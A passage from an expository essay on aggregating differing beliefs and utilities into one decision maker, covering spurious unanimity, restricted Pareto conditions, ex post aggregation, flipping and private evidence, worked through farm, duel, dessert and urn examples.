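Plan f brings a good harvest and no birds if E happens, and a failed harvest with thriving birds if it doesn't. Plan g does the reverse. Ann prefers f by 0.504 to 0.496, and Bob prefers it by 0.5032 to 0.4968. The example uses a spinner only for convenience, because by a theorem of the mathematician Lyapunov, which Gilboa and colleagues use in their proof, parties like these can always divide the states in proportions they all accept.

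Mongin concludes that, under Savage's axioms, there are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity for any two parties who differ in both beliefs and utilities. But the number of cases is a poor measure of how much the parties stand to lose. In the example, each sibling would lose less than 0.01 if the manager chose the other plan.

### Raiffa's panel of experts

Raiffa's 1968 example concerned a decision maker with a panel of expert advisers. The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse give his figures in their chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008). Two experts compare two options, and the result depends on which of two states holds:

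| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of option 1 (state 1, state 2) | Utility of option 2 (state 1, state 2) | Expected utility of option 1 | Expected utility of option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second expert | 0.8 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Averages of the above | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Both experts recommend option 2. But if the decision maker averages the experts' probabilities and, separately, their utilities, option 1 ranks well above option 2.

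Raiffa thought the decision maker should choose option 1. In the decision maker's place, Raiffa would ask the experts about their probabilities and utilities separately, and "compromise at the primitive levels of disagreement". He would adopt the points on which they agreed, unless they agreed only because their disagreements cancelled out. He accepted that he might then choose an act that every expert thought worse than an available alternative.

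This is convincing when the experts only advise someone else, who uses their opinions as evidence and will live with the result. But Ann's and Bob's utilities describe what they themselves stand to gain or lose. Raiffa nevertheless extended his view to groups that decide for themselves. He suggested that the members imagine their organisation as a higher decision maker and themselves as its expert advisers.

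He also assumed he did not have to worry about the organisation's morale or survival. Two parties who are free not to merge can't assume this. If both expect the merged agent to choose badly, they may never build it.

### Objections to the argument

The third premise forbids the merged agent to arbitrate between conflicting reasons. A farm manager can't obey it for long, because the manager has to plant something. The manager already arbitrates when the siblings' tastes conflict, by weighting their utilities. Mongin can reply that the weights come from outside the Pareto principle, and that his premise only limits what the principle can justify by itself. On this reading the argument holds, but it shows only that the merged agent needs some way to settle conflicts of belief and that unanimity does not supply one.

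Ann and Bob's reasons conflict, but it also doesn't follow that they support no conclusion, because both sets of reasons support wheat. If the manager knew that one sibling was right about everything, without knowing which, it could safely plant wheat. The agreement stops supporting wheat only if the manager may separate beliefs from values and recombine them. The cousins Carol and Dan, who each combine one sibling's forecast with the other's tastes, prefer barley. In the duel, combining either man's utilities with the other's beliefs gives the fight an expected utility of −4.4.

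According to Hild (2001), *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1990 that a group should consider all of these combinations. Separating beliefs from values seems reasonable for the farm, because the chance of a dry summer does not depend on what anyone hopes to get from it, and being right about the weather is no sign of being right about birds. Someone who thinks that a party's beliefs and values must be accepted or rejected together has less reason to call the agreement spurious.

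One could also reply that the siblings' reasons agree when described properly. Each could say, "Wheat gives me the best chance of getting what I care about." Mongin concedes that the diagnosis depends on how we describe reasons. But if this description counted, no agreement between expected-utility maximisers would ever be spurious, because everyone who prefers an act can say the same of it. The word "I" also refers to a different person each time, so the shared sentence does not give the manager one common reason to adopt. Mongin uses expected utility theory as the standard, so a reason for ranking acts has to be a probability or a utility.

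We can also describe reasons too finely. If Ann and Bob both cared about the harvest and gave a dry summer probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, it would be odd to call their agreement on wheat spurious just because those probabilities differ. When Mongin tentatively restricts the Pareto principle to genuine unanimity, he requires only that the parties rank the relevant probabilities and utilities the same way.

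The boundary is less clear when the parties' beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who hold the same set of beliefs but whose agreement is still spurious. This could happen on the farm if both siblings accept every probability of a dry summer from 0.4 to 0.7, and each judges a crop by the most favourable probability in this range. Ann would then judge wheat by 0.7 and Bob by 0.4, and both would prefer it for opposite reasons, as before.

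### Whether overriding the parties disrespects them

Ann and Bob might have a simpler complaint, which is that they never asked the manager they hired to overrule them. They both want wheat, and the choice affects nobody else. When the manager plants barley, each of them loses 0.1 by their own reckoning.

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel. They do not claim that the duel should not take place. A government can act on this distinction because it can permit a choice it thinks unwise. A manager has less room to do so, since it plants whichever crop it ranks higher.

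If the siblings kept the right to give the manager orders whenever they agree, the manager would sometimes have to act against its own ranking. By Mongin's theorem, its conduct as a whole could not maximise expected utility for any single set of beliefs and tastes that gave weight to both siblings.

Even spurious agreement can give a decision authority. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a group considering whether to require a two-thirds majority for a proposed amendment. Supporters and opponents of the amendment each believe that more than two thirds of the voters are on their side, so everyone backs the rule, expecting it to bring the result they want. They can't all be right, so their agreement is poor evidence that the rule is good. But because everyone agreed to the rule, the losers can hardly complain that someone imposed it on them.

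The siblings' agreement on wheat works in the same way. It gives the manager a reason to plant wheat if they tell it to, but no reason to think wheat is the better crop. The complaint about respect therefore seems to be a good argument for letting the parties decide some things themselves, but a weaker argument about what the merged agent should prefer when they leave the decision to it.

The philosopher John Broome makes a similar distinction. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he rejects the Pareto principle as "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals prefer with what is good overall. He thinks we should link preferences with what ought to come about, as democrats do, or link what is good for individuals with what is good overall. Ann and Bob both want wheat, so the democratic approach favours wheat. On the second approach, we compare how good each crop is for each sibling, which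 depends on how likely a dry summer is, whatever either of them thinks. If we weight the siblings equally, barley is better overall at every probability.

Broome's distinction is useful to people designing a merged agent, because they have to decide whether it should carry out their wishes or look after their interests. The distinction is less useful if the parties have no interests apart from their preferences, as may be true of two companies.

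### Applying the Pareto principle only to outcomes

Some economists had already limited the Pareto principle before Mongin wrote about reasons. The *ex post* school, whose best-known member is Peter Hammond, applies it only to outcomes, so the parties' shared preferences between uncertain acts don't bind the merged agent. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), Hammond credited the idea to a 1967 footnote by Peter Diamond. Diamond had followed the *ex ante* approach himself but thought the alternative could be interesting.

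An ex post manager combines the siblings' utilities for each outcome into one utility function, settles on its own probability of a dry summer, and then ranks the crops by expected utility. Hammond (1982), in *Utilitarianism, Uncertainty and Information*, insists on the last step because an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to revise its plans as events unfold. Such an agent would have to guard against its own later choices, like someone who avoids a drug because he foresees becoming addicted.

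This approach keeps the merged agent coherent and avoids both the duel and the mistake with the experts. According to Mongin and Pivato, the ex ante and ex post criteria can both be satisfied under risk but not under uncertainty. This is essentially the same fact as the failure of Harsanyi's theorem when beliefs differ. Mongin adds that the ex post school's name is misleading, because its members are not concerned with timing. They also accept the ex ante principle when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

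He mainly objects that the school does not say which probabilities the merged agent should use. With equal weights, this gap doesn't affect the manager's choice, since barley is better whatever the chance of a dry summer. With three quarters of the weight on Ann, the choice depends on p, the manager's probability of a dry summer. Wheat is worth 0.25 + 0.5p and barley is worth 0.575, so the manager should plant wheat if p is above 0.65, which lies between Bob's 0.4 and Ann's 0.7.

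Hammond told Mongin that the merged agent could use a separate procedure to derive its probabilities from those of the parties. In any case, the merged agent should not ignore what the parties prefer before the uncertainty is resolved, because those preferences reveal their beliefs. Mongin uses an urn example to show that these beliefs can be valuable evidence.

### Outcomes that are themselves uncertain

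Hild, Jeffrey and Risse raise a deeper objection to the ex post approach. An "outcome" is usually an uncertain prospect that we have chosen not to examine further. A good harvest can sell for a high price or a low one, and thriving birds may or may not return next year. The parties may therefore agree about an outcome for opposite reasons, just as they may about an act. If this is why the merged agent must not rely on their agreement about acts, the same reason can rule out relying on their agreement about outcomes.

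They illustrate this with two diners who must order the same courses and are deciding whether to have dessert. Each gives no dessert a value of 0. The first diner values dessert at 8 and the second at 4, so the group's total is 12 and they order it. But each diner's value is an average over what the dessert might be:

| | Probability of ice cream | Value of ice cream | Probability of pie | Value of pie | Value of dessert |
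|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diner | 1/4 | −16 | 3/4 | 16 | 8 |
| Second diner | 3/4 | 16 | 1/4 | −32 | 4 |
| Group | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −16 | −8 |

If the group adds the diners' values and averages their probabilities at this level of detail, dessert is worth −8 and the group declines it. If the diners also distinguish chocolate from vanilla ice cream, the group's values become −68 for chocolate, 220 for vanilla and −16 for pie, with averaged probabilities of 5/16, 3/16 and 1/2. Dessert is then worth 12 to the group again. Neither diner has changed their mind, since dessert is still worth 8 to one and 4 to the other. Further distinctions can reverse the group's choice as many times as we like. The three philosophers call this *flipping* and had already published the objection in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (2003).

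Levi's method has the same problem. Hild proved that it gives the same answer at every level of detail only if it ignores all mixed combinations of one party's beliefs with another's values. It then becomes ordinary ex ante aggregation, which is subject to Mongin's impossibility theorem.

One response is to describe outcomes so completely that no uncertainty remains. Broome does this in his chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues. He gives up the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects, since even rational and well-informed people can disagree about probabilities, for example the probability that Scotland will leave the United Kingdom. He keeps it for complete histories of the world. Flipping can't arise there, because a complete history leaves nothing to refine. But nobody can list complete histories or say what each is worth to each party, so a working manager has to stop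 at a coarser description.

Mongin finds this kind of objection to the ex post school powerful. But a merged agent with one fixed list of outcomes is still coherent, because it has one set of probabilities and one utility function. The reversals occur between merged agents built from different lists. The parties therefore have to agree on a list, and whoever writes it may be able to decide what the merged agent does.

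Flipping also results from the diners' original disagreement. If they had agreed on the probabilities at every level, the group's value for dessert would have stayed at 12.

### Spurious agreement without uncertainty

Mongin goes further than the ex post school and argues that unanimity can be spurious even when the parties know exactly what will happen. In his modified bridge example, everyone is certain that the old way of life will disappear and that the poor will have more convenience. The cynics welcome the loss of the old ways but regret the convenience, because they expect the poor to demand more political influence once they are better off. The sentimentalists have the opposite attitude to each consequence. Both groups think that the good outweighs the bad, so everyone supports the bridge. Mongin holds that this agreement doesn't bind the merged agent either. The agent would have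 to decide for itself whether the consequences are good on the whole, and the Pareto principle can't settle that.

This extension is less convincing than the argument about uncertainty. Suppose each group assigns utility 3 to the consequence it likes and −1 to the one it dislikes. The bridge is then worth 2 to each group, and any weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights supports it. Both groups know what they are getting, and neither will be disappointed. Similarly, in ordinary trade, a buyer prefers the bread and the baker prefers the money, and nobody thinks their opposite tastes are a reason to stop the sale. In the duel, by contrast, one man is certain to get something very different from what he expected.

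Better examples involve no uncertainty, and the parties in them disagree about two things at once. Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, extends Mongin's argument from people's reasons to their whole perspectives. He argues that when people form preferences by combining several criteria, a group that takes those criteria directly into account will naturally violate the Pareto principle.

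For example, two owners are considering replacing their farmhouse, and they judge the new design by comfort and looks. The first gives comfort a weight of 0.8 and looks 0.2. She scores the new house 1 point above the old one for comfort and 2 points below it for looks, so her total is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 in favour of the new house. The second owner's weights and scores are the same but with the two criteria swapped, so his total is also 0.4. If they average their weights and scores separately, each criterion has a weight of 0.5 and a score of −0.5, and the new house's total is 0.5 below the old one's.

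The weights correspond to the probabilities in the farm example, and the scores correspond to the utilities. If the owners had agreed on either the weights or the scores, averaging would have preserved their shared preference.

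## Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

The farmhouse example suggests a way to limit the Pareto principle. Conflicting reasons can cancel out only when the parties disagree about both probabilities and utilities, so it should be safer to follow a shared preference when they agree about either one. Gilboa and colleagues proposed a rule based on this idea in 2004. The merged agent must follow a unanimous preference between two acts only if the parties agree on the probabilities of the acts' outcomes. They proved that this rule is enough to make the merged agent's utility a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities a weighted sum of theirs.

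### Agreed events and lotteries

An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the summer is dry. It is an *agreed event* if every party gives it the same probability. Ann gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.4, so it is not an agreed event. A fair coin landing heads is an agreed event if they both give it a probability of 0.5.

Gilboa and colleagues call an act a *lottery* if the parties agree on how likely each of its outcomes is. More exactly, for any set of outcomes, the parties must assign the same probability to the act producing an outcome in that set. Planting barley is a lottery for Ann and Bob because its result is the same in any weather. Planting wheat is not a lottery for them because its result depends on whether the summer is dry, and they disagree about how likely that is. It would be a lottery if Ann were merging with her cousin Carol,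 who shares her forecast.

The *restricted Pareto condition* requires the merged agent to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every party is. Both acts have to be lotteries, so the condition doesn't apply to the choice between wheat and barley, or to the duel.

The theorem assumes that the parties and the merged agent all maximise subjective expected utility, that none of them is indifferent between all outcomes, and that they can divide the states as finely as they like. The restricted Pareto condition then holds exactly when

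p0 = v1 × p1 + … + vn × pn, where the weights v1, …, vn add up to one, and

u0 = a1 × u1 + … + an × un, up to a constant.

The two sets of weights are independent, so Ann could have three quarters of the weight on utilities but only a third of the weight on beliefs.

Gilboa and colleagues found the result about beliefs more surprising than the one about utilities. Their condition covers only acts whose probabilities the parties agree on, yet it constrains the merged agent's beliefs about events on which the parties disagree.

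### How the proof works

Suppose every party gives an event probability one half, and the merged agent prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act brings x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another act swaps the outcomes. Every party believes both acts give an even chance of x or y, so it is indifferent between them however it ranks x and y. Both acts are lotteries, so the merged agent must be indifferent too. Since it prefers x to y, it must also give the event probability one half.

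This fact about even chances has a much wider consequence, which is that the merged agent's probability for any event depends only on the parties' probabilities for it. Suppose it didn't. Say Ann gives probability 0.7 to each of two events, E and F, and Bob gives 0.4 to each, but the manager gives 0.6 to E and 0.5 to F. Now toss a fair coin, and consider the event that either the coin lands heads and E happens, or it lands tails and F doesn't happen. The probabilities of this event are:

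Ann: ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5

Bob: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5

Manager: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55

Both siblings give the event probability one half but the manager doesn't, which the swapping argument has ruled out. The proof doesn't need an actual coin. Each event has a list of the probabilities that the parties and the merged agent give it, and Lyapunov's theorem implies that any weighted average of two events' lists is itself the list for some event.

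We can also use Lyapunov's theorem to show that the merged agent's probability is a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities. The average of the lists for two events is itself the list for some event, and the merged agent's probability for that event is the average of its probabilities for the first two. The merged agent must give the same probability to any other event with the same entries for the parties. So averaging the parties' probabilities always averages the merged agent's in the same proportions, which makes its probability a linear function of theirs. The function has no constant term because everyone gives the impossible event probability zero. The weights add up to one because everyone gives the certain event probability one.

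For the utilities, Lyapunov's theorem lets us divide the states into agreed events with any probabilities that add up to one. Every ordinary gamble, such as a 60 per cent chance of a good harvest, then corresponds to some lottery. The merged agent shares the agreed probabilities, because its probabilities are weighted sums of the individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. Everyone therefore assigns the same probabilities to these gambles, so Harsanyi's theorem applies.

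The converse has a short proof. If the merged agent's beliefs and utilities are weighted sums of this kind, its expected utility for a lottery is the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, up to a constant. When every party is indifferent between two lotteries, each term in the sum is the same for both, so the merged agent is also indifferent.

### A case with four states

Suppose Ann assigns probability 0.8 to a dry summer and Bob assigns it 0.2, and both think a certain coin is fair whatever the weather.

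| State | Ann | Bob | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dry, heads | 0.4 | 0.1 | a |
| 2: wet, heads | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 − a |
| 3: dry, tails | 0.4 | 0.1 | a |
| 4: wet, tails | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 − a |

Both siblings give probability one half to the event {1, 2}, in which the coin lands heads, and to the event {2, 3}. By the swapping argument, the manager must do the same. If the manager gives state 1 probability a, then state 3 must also get a, and states 2 and 4 must each get 0.5 − a. Ann's probabilities are the case a = 0.4, and Bob's are the case a = 0.1. Every other permitted value of a gives a weighted sum of the two, with a weight of (a − 0.1)/0.3 on Ann's probabilities and the rest on Bob's. The manager's beliefs must therefore lie on the straight line through the siblings' beliefs.

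The condition requires the manager to treat the coin as fair and independent of the weather. It puts no limit on the manager's probability of a dry summer, which is 2a. If a is zero, the manager is certain that the summer will be wet, although both siblings give a dry summer a probability of at least 0.2. Ann's weight is then −1/3 and Bob's is 4/3, so the manager's belief is further from Ann's than Bob's is.

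The condition restricts the manager more when the siblings disagree about several things, because the same weights must apply to all of them. Suppose Ann assigns probability 0.2 to a high grain price and Bob assigns 0.8. If the manager assigns 0.5 to a dry summer, halfway between the siblings' probabilities, it must also assign 0.5 to a high price.

This rules out some sensible managers. Suppose Ann is the better judge of the weather and Bob of the grain market, so the manager wants to adopt her 0.8 for a dry summer and his 0.8 for a high price. Consider the event that the coin lands heads and the summer is dry, or lands tails and the price is high. Both siblings give it probability one half, Ann mostly because of the weather and Bob mostly because of the price. The manager gives it 0.8, which violates the restricted Pareto condition.

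The siblings agree on one half because two disagreements cancel out, which is also what made their agreement on wheat suspicious. The condition removes conflicts between beliefs and tastes, but it still relies on agreement that can hide conflicts within the beliefs, including those caused by different private evidence.

### The need for finely divisible states

The theorem can fail completely when there are only a few states. Suppose the summer can be dry, average or wet, and the siblings have no coin:

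| Event | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wet | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dry or average | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Dry or wet | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average or wet | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The siblings disagree about the probability of every one of these events, so an act is a lottery only if it brings the same outcome in every state. The manager can then hold any beliefs, even ones off the line through the siblings' beliefs, such as a probability of 0.9 for a wet summer. The result about utilities also fails, because Harsanyi's argument uses gambles and there are none whose chances both siblings accept. Li (2022) gives a similar case in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, in which one person assigns three states equal probability and another rules out the first state and divides the probability equally between the other two.

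A shared random device solves the problem. Suppose the siblings have a fair die, and consider the event that the summer is average, or that it is dry and the die shows four or less:

Ann: 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 19/30

Bob: 0.5 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 19/30

If they have a spinner that they can divide as finely as they like, the full theorem applies, and the manager must give this event probability 19/30 too. It can no longer give a wet summer probability 0.9, because that would leave at most 0.1 for the event. Designers of a merged agent can easily agree on a random device, so the assumption isn't very demanding for them.

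Pivato and Tchouante use natural events on whose probabilities even people with very different beliefs almost agree. Ann and Bob may disagree about how much rain will fall, but if someone measured it precisely enough, both would give each possible value of a late decimal digit a probability of about one tenth. They apply the Pareto principle only to acts that depend on events like these. They prove that the merged agent's utility must again be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but this restricted principle does not constrain its beliefs.

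Pivato and Tchouante handle beliefs with a separate condition, which covers acts that have only two possible outcomes, when all the parties rank those outcomes the same way. For parties who maximise expected utility, this condition makes the merged agent's probabilities a weighted average of theirs and doesn't constrain its utilities. They argue for this separation because choosing beliefs is a question about knowledge and choosing utilities is a question of ethics, and they see no reason why one theorem should settle both. The case of the weather and the grain price supports them. How far the manager trusts Ann's forecast should depend on how good a forecaster she is, which has nothing to do with how much her harvest matters.

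### Keeping the weights positive

Gilboa and colleagues worried that the impossibility results might give a ruling party an excuse to ignore minorities, on the grounds that no one could represent everybody. They hoped their theorem would remove this excuse. But they acknowledge that the restricted Pareto condition permits dictatorship. A manager who copied Ann in everything would satisfy it, and so would one who gave Bob's utilities a negative weight.

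In Harsanyi's theorem, stronger forms of the Pareto principle remove the need for negative weights on the utilities. They do the same here when we apply them to lotteries.

This doesn't work for beliefs. In the case with four states, every permitted manager gives the agreed events the same probabilities, whatever the value of a. Managers with the same utilities therefore rank all lotteries the same way, so a condition on lotteries alone cannot exclude the manager who is certain of a wet summer. Excluding that manager requires a condition that covers events on which the parties disagree.

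Alon and Gayer (2016) proposed a condition, restated by Li, that applies to bets between two outcomes everyone ranks the same way. If every party thinks event E is at least as likely as event F, the merged agent must find a bet on E at least as good as a bet on F. Suppose one sibling gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Both would rather win a prize if the summer is dry than win it with a known chance of 0.1, so the manager can't give a dry summer a probability below 0.1. Repeating the comparison with other known chances shows that the manager's probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

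Billot and Qu (2021) reach the same kind of result with a single condition in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*. Their "belief-proof" Pareto condition restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that a merged agent satisfies this condition exactly when its utilities and beliefs are each a *convex combination* of the parties' own, a weighted average with no negative weights. The result holds in Anscombe and Aumann's framework as well as Savage's, so it doesn't depend on finely divisible states.

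A condition of this kind can bind the manager where the restricted one doesn't. Let the siblings' probabilities of a dry summer again be 0.7 and 0.4, and let the reasonable probabilities run from 0.4 to 0.7. The siblings' agreement on wheat doesn't bind the manager, because Ann would prefer barley if she gave a dry summer a probability of 0.4. Now suppose that one plan brings a good harvest and thriving birds if the summer is dry and neither if it is wet, while another brings both with a known chance of 0.3 and otherwise neither. Each sibling prefers the first plan at every reasonable probability, so the manager must prefer it too. The restricted Pareto condition doesn't apply here, because the first plan isn't a lottery.

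### Choosing the weights

None of these conditions determine the size of the weights. Brandl (2020) points out in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that a theorem about weighted sums may therefore rule nothing out. Suppose three people are choosing among three crops, and each gives a utility of 1 to their favourite crop, which is different for each person, and 0 to the other two. If a manager's utilities for the crops are 5, 2 and 9, they equal a weighted sum of the three people's utilities, with weights of 3, 0 and 7, plus a constant of 2. Any other utilities the manager might have can also be written this way, even without negative weights. Brandl observes that when there are at least as many parties as outcomes, weighted sums of the parties' utilities usually include every possible utility function.

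To determine the weights, Brandl considers how a rule for merging agents should behave across different groups. The main axiom, *restricted monotonicity*, concerns a party who starts with no preferences. Suppose Dan is indifferent to everything, and the manager, who acts for him and the other relatives, is indifferent between two plans. Dan then comes to prefer the first plan. If his new beliefs and the manager's existing ones agree on the probability of every outcome of each plan, the manager must now prefer the first plan too.

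Brandl limits the axiom to plans with shared probabilities to avoid spurious agreement. In one of his examples, the first agent is 90 per cent sure of one state, and the second is 90 per cent sure of the other. A risky act gives each agent an expected utility of 0.9, because each likes its outcome in the state they expect. A safe act gives the first agent 0.9 and the second 0.8. Suppose the merged agent is indifferent between the acts before the second agent has any preferences. Without the limit, the second agent's new preference for the risky act would make the merged agent choose it. But if the two agents shared any probability between 20 and 90 per cent for the state the first agent expects, both would prefer the safe act.

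Restricted monotonicity implies that when Dan acquires preferences, the manager's new beliefs must be a mixture of its old beliefs and Dan's. The weights on the other relatives' beliefs therefore stay in the same proportion to one another. Together with three of the milder axioms below, restricted monotonicity implies that every party gets a positive weight that depends only on that party's own preferences.

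*Independence of redundant acts* then makes the weights constant. This axiom applies to a set of acts when all the parties find each act outside the set exactly as good as some act inside it. How the parties rank the outside acts should then not affect how the manager ranks the acts in the set.

The other four axioms are milder. If all the parties are indifferent to everything, the manager is too. The manager has the same beliefs as one party only if it would have held them without that party. Small changes in the parties' preferences cause only small changes in the manager's, and the parties' names make no difference.

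Brandl proves that only one rule satisfies all six axioms, except when the parties' tastes are all identical or exactly opposite. The rule ignores anyone who is indifferent to everything. It takes the plain average of the remaining parties' probabilities, scales each party's utility from 0 to 1, and adds up the utilities. For Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, it produces the same manager as before, who plants barley. If the rule may treat parties differently by name, it can give them unequal weights, but the weights can't depend on their beliefs or tastes.

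The proof needs at least three parties and four outcomes. Brandl leaves open whether the result holds for two parties, which is Ann and Bob's case.

Equal treatment is also harder to defend for beliefs than for utilities, because it gives a meteorologist's forecast no more weight than anyone else's guess. For utilities, the problem is the scale, as when Bob's dread of selling the farm changed the manager's choice of crop. Brandl accepts that the scale makes sense only if the outcomes include the best and the worst that could feasibly happen to each party, and that independence of redundant acts loses its appeal when the set of outcomes changes between decisions.

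The parties could instead derive the weights from how much they trust one another. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, describe people who repeatedly revise their opinions by averaging them with other people's. In one of their examples, the first person gives equal weight to both opinions, while the second gives a quarter of the weight to the first person's opinion and three quarters to their own. If Ann and Bob used these weights, with Ann as the first person, their probabilities of a dry summer would move from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.475 after one round and converge to 0.5, the average of their original beliefs with a third of the weight on Ann's. Ann's belief counts for less because she gave Bob's opinion more weight than he gave hers, which is a doubtful reason for trusting her forecast less.

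Billot and Qu then apply a Pareto condition with two parts. The merged agent must favour an act if all the parties favour it, either when each uses their own beliefs with the joint utilities or when each uses their own utilities with the joint beliefs. They prove that the condition holds exactly when deliberation produces weighted sums of the original beliefs and of the original utilities. In the farm example, both parts support barley. If the joint utilities count the harvest and the birds equally, barley beats wheat on either sibling's forecast, as before. At the joint probability of 0.5, Ann prefers barley and Bob is indifferent.

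Weights can also come from how much the parties care about each other's outcomes, as in Mori's *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026). Suppose Ann weighs her harvest four times as heavily as Bob's birds, and Bob weighs the two equally. Mori's rule takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is the square root of 4 × 1, so the manager weighs the harvest twice as heavily as the birds. The rule doesn't require a common scale from 0 to 1, because doubling the numbers on Ann's utility scale would halve every ratio and leave the manager's choices unchanged.

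Mori derives this rule for known probabilities, replacing the Pareto principle with deference to each person on choices that affect only that person's outcomes. When people hold different beliefs, a modified version of this deference again makes the merged agent's utilities and probabilities linear combinations of theirs, but Mori's rule for the weights applies only to the utilities.

### What the merged agent overrides

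The manager who plants barley against both siblings' wishes satisfies the restricted Pareto condition. The condition doesn't require this choice, but Mongin's theorem implies that any manager who maximises expected utility and gives weight to both siblings' utilities will sometimes override a preference they share.

The siblings can work out how much they stand to lose. Suppose they could also plant rice, which needs a flooded field. In a wet summer the harvest is good and there are no birds, but in a dry summer the crop fails and the birds thrive.

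| Expected utility of | Wheat | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (dry summer: 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bob (dry summer: 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Manager (dry summer: 0.55, equal weights) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If rice had even a slight extra advantage, the manager would plant it. By their own reckonings, Ann would then lose almost 0.4 and Bob almost 0.2, which are large losses on scales from 0 to 1.

If the siblings had shared a forecast, they couldn't both have expected to lose, because at any single probability of a dry summer, one loses whatever the other gains from planting wheat instead of rice. The manager therefore sees no loss overall. But Ann and Bob must decide whether to build the manager while they still hold different forecasts, and by those forecasts both would be worse off whenever it made a choice like this.

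The total of almost 0.6 is the largest combined loss Ann and Bob can have when they disagree only about the weather. If the manager weights them equally and uses a probability between theirs, their combined loss on any choice can't exceed twice the gap between their probabilities. If Ann gave a dry summer a probability of 0.70 and Bob gave it 0.69, the limit would be 0.02.

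## Private evidence, updating and how to average beliefs

The restricted Pareto condition assumes that a merged agent can safely rely on probabilities the parties agree on. But parties can agree on a probability because each has seen only part of the evidence. If they pooled their evidence, they might arrive at a very different one.

### Mongin's urn

Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one ball in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who knows the proportions but sees neither ball wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). The observer asks each person separately whether an even number is more or less likely than an odd one.

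Someone who drew a black ball thinks the other person probably did too, and so gives an even number a probability of 0.9. Someone who drew a white ball gives it only 0.1, because the number is even only if the other ball is also white. Suppose both people answer that an even number is less likely than an odd one. Each would give this answer only after drawing a white ball, so the observer can infer that both balls are white and the number is certainly even.

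Both people give an even number a probability of 0.1, so every weighted average is also 0.1. Yet the observer should give it a probability of 1. Mongin concludes that a merged agent need not judge one event more probable than another, even when all the parties do. This also counts against linear pooling, which always preserves such unanimous judgements.

The example depends on the two people not hearing each other's answers. If the observer announced them, each person could work out the colour of the other's ball, and both would become certain that the number was even. But Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of rounds of announcements, there is a case where the parties still agree on the wrong answer at the end.

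### Agreement for the same reasons

Mongin tentatively proposes that only genuine unanimity binds the merged agent. Under this principle, the manager would not have to follow the siblings' agreement on wheat, and the impossibility theorem is avoided. But Mongin proves that any expected-utility maximiser who follows the principle must adopt the parties' unanimous judgements about which events are more probable.

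To prove this, suppose every party prefers outcome c to outcome d. They all prefer c for certain to d for certain, and for the same reason, so the merged agent must prefer c too. Set everyone's utility at 1 for c and 0 for d. For each agent, a bet that yields c if an event happens and d otherwise has an expected utility equal to that agent's probability for the event. If every party thinks E more probable than F, they all prefer the bet on E to the bet on F, again for the same reasons. The merged agent must share this preference, so it must think E more probable than F too.

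In the urn example, both people would rather bet on an odd number. If the observer followed them, it would be certain to lose.

Their agreement passes Mongin's test for genuine unanimity, because they want the same prize and hold the same probability. But the beliefs behind that probability conflict, since each thinks, "I drew the white ball and you drew a black one." Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, calls such agreement *indirectly spurious*. In his example, everyone believes that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

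### Two surveys

The urn is a contrived case, because the second white ball reverses the meaning of the first. Agreement can also mislead when all the evidence supports the same hypothesis.

Suppose Ann and Bob are thinking of drilling a well, and each gives water a probability of 0.5. Each hires a surveyor without telling the other. A survey comes out positive with probability 0.8 if there is water and 0.2 if there isn't, and the two surveys err independently. Both surveys come out positive. Each result favours water by 4 to 1, so Ann and Bob both now give water a probability of 0.8, and any average of their beliefs is 0.8. But the two results together favour water by 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

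Let the well be worth 1 to each sibling if there is water and −9 if there isn't. Its expected utility is:

at a probability of 0.8: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

at a probability of 16/17: 16/17 × 1 − 1/17 × 9 = 7/17, or about 0.41

Both siblings refuse to drill, but each would agree after seeing the other's survey. Weak Pareto still requires the merged agent to refuse. The restricted Pareto condition does not avoid this result, because it requires the merged agent to assign a probability of 0.8 to finding water, and an agent with that belief refuses unless it is working against the siblings.

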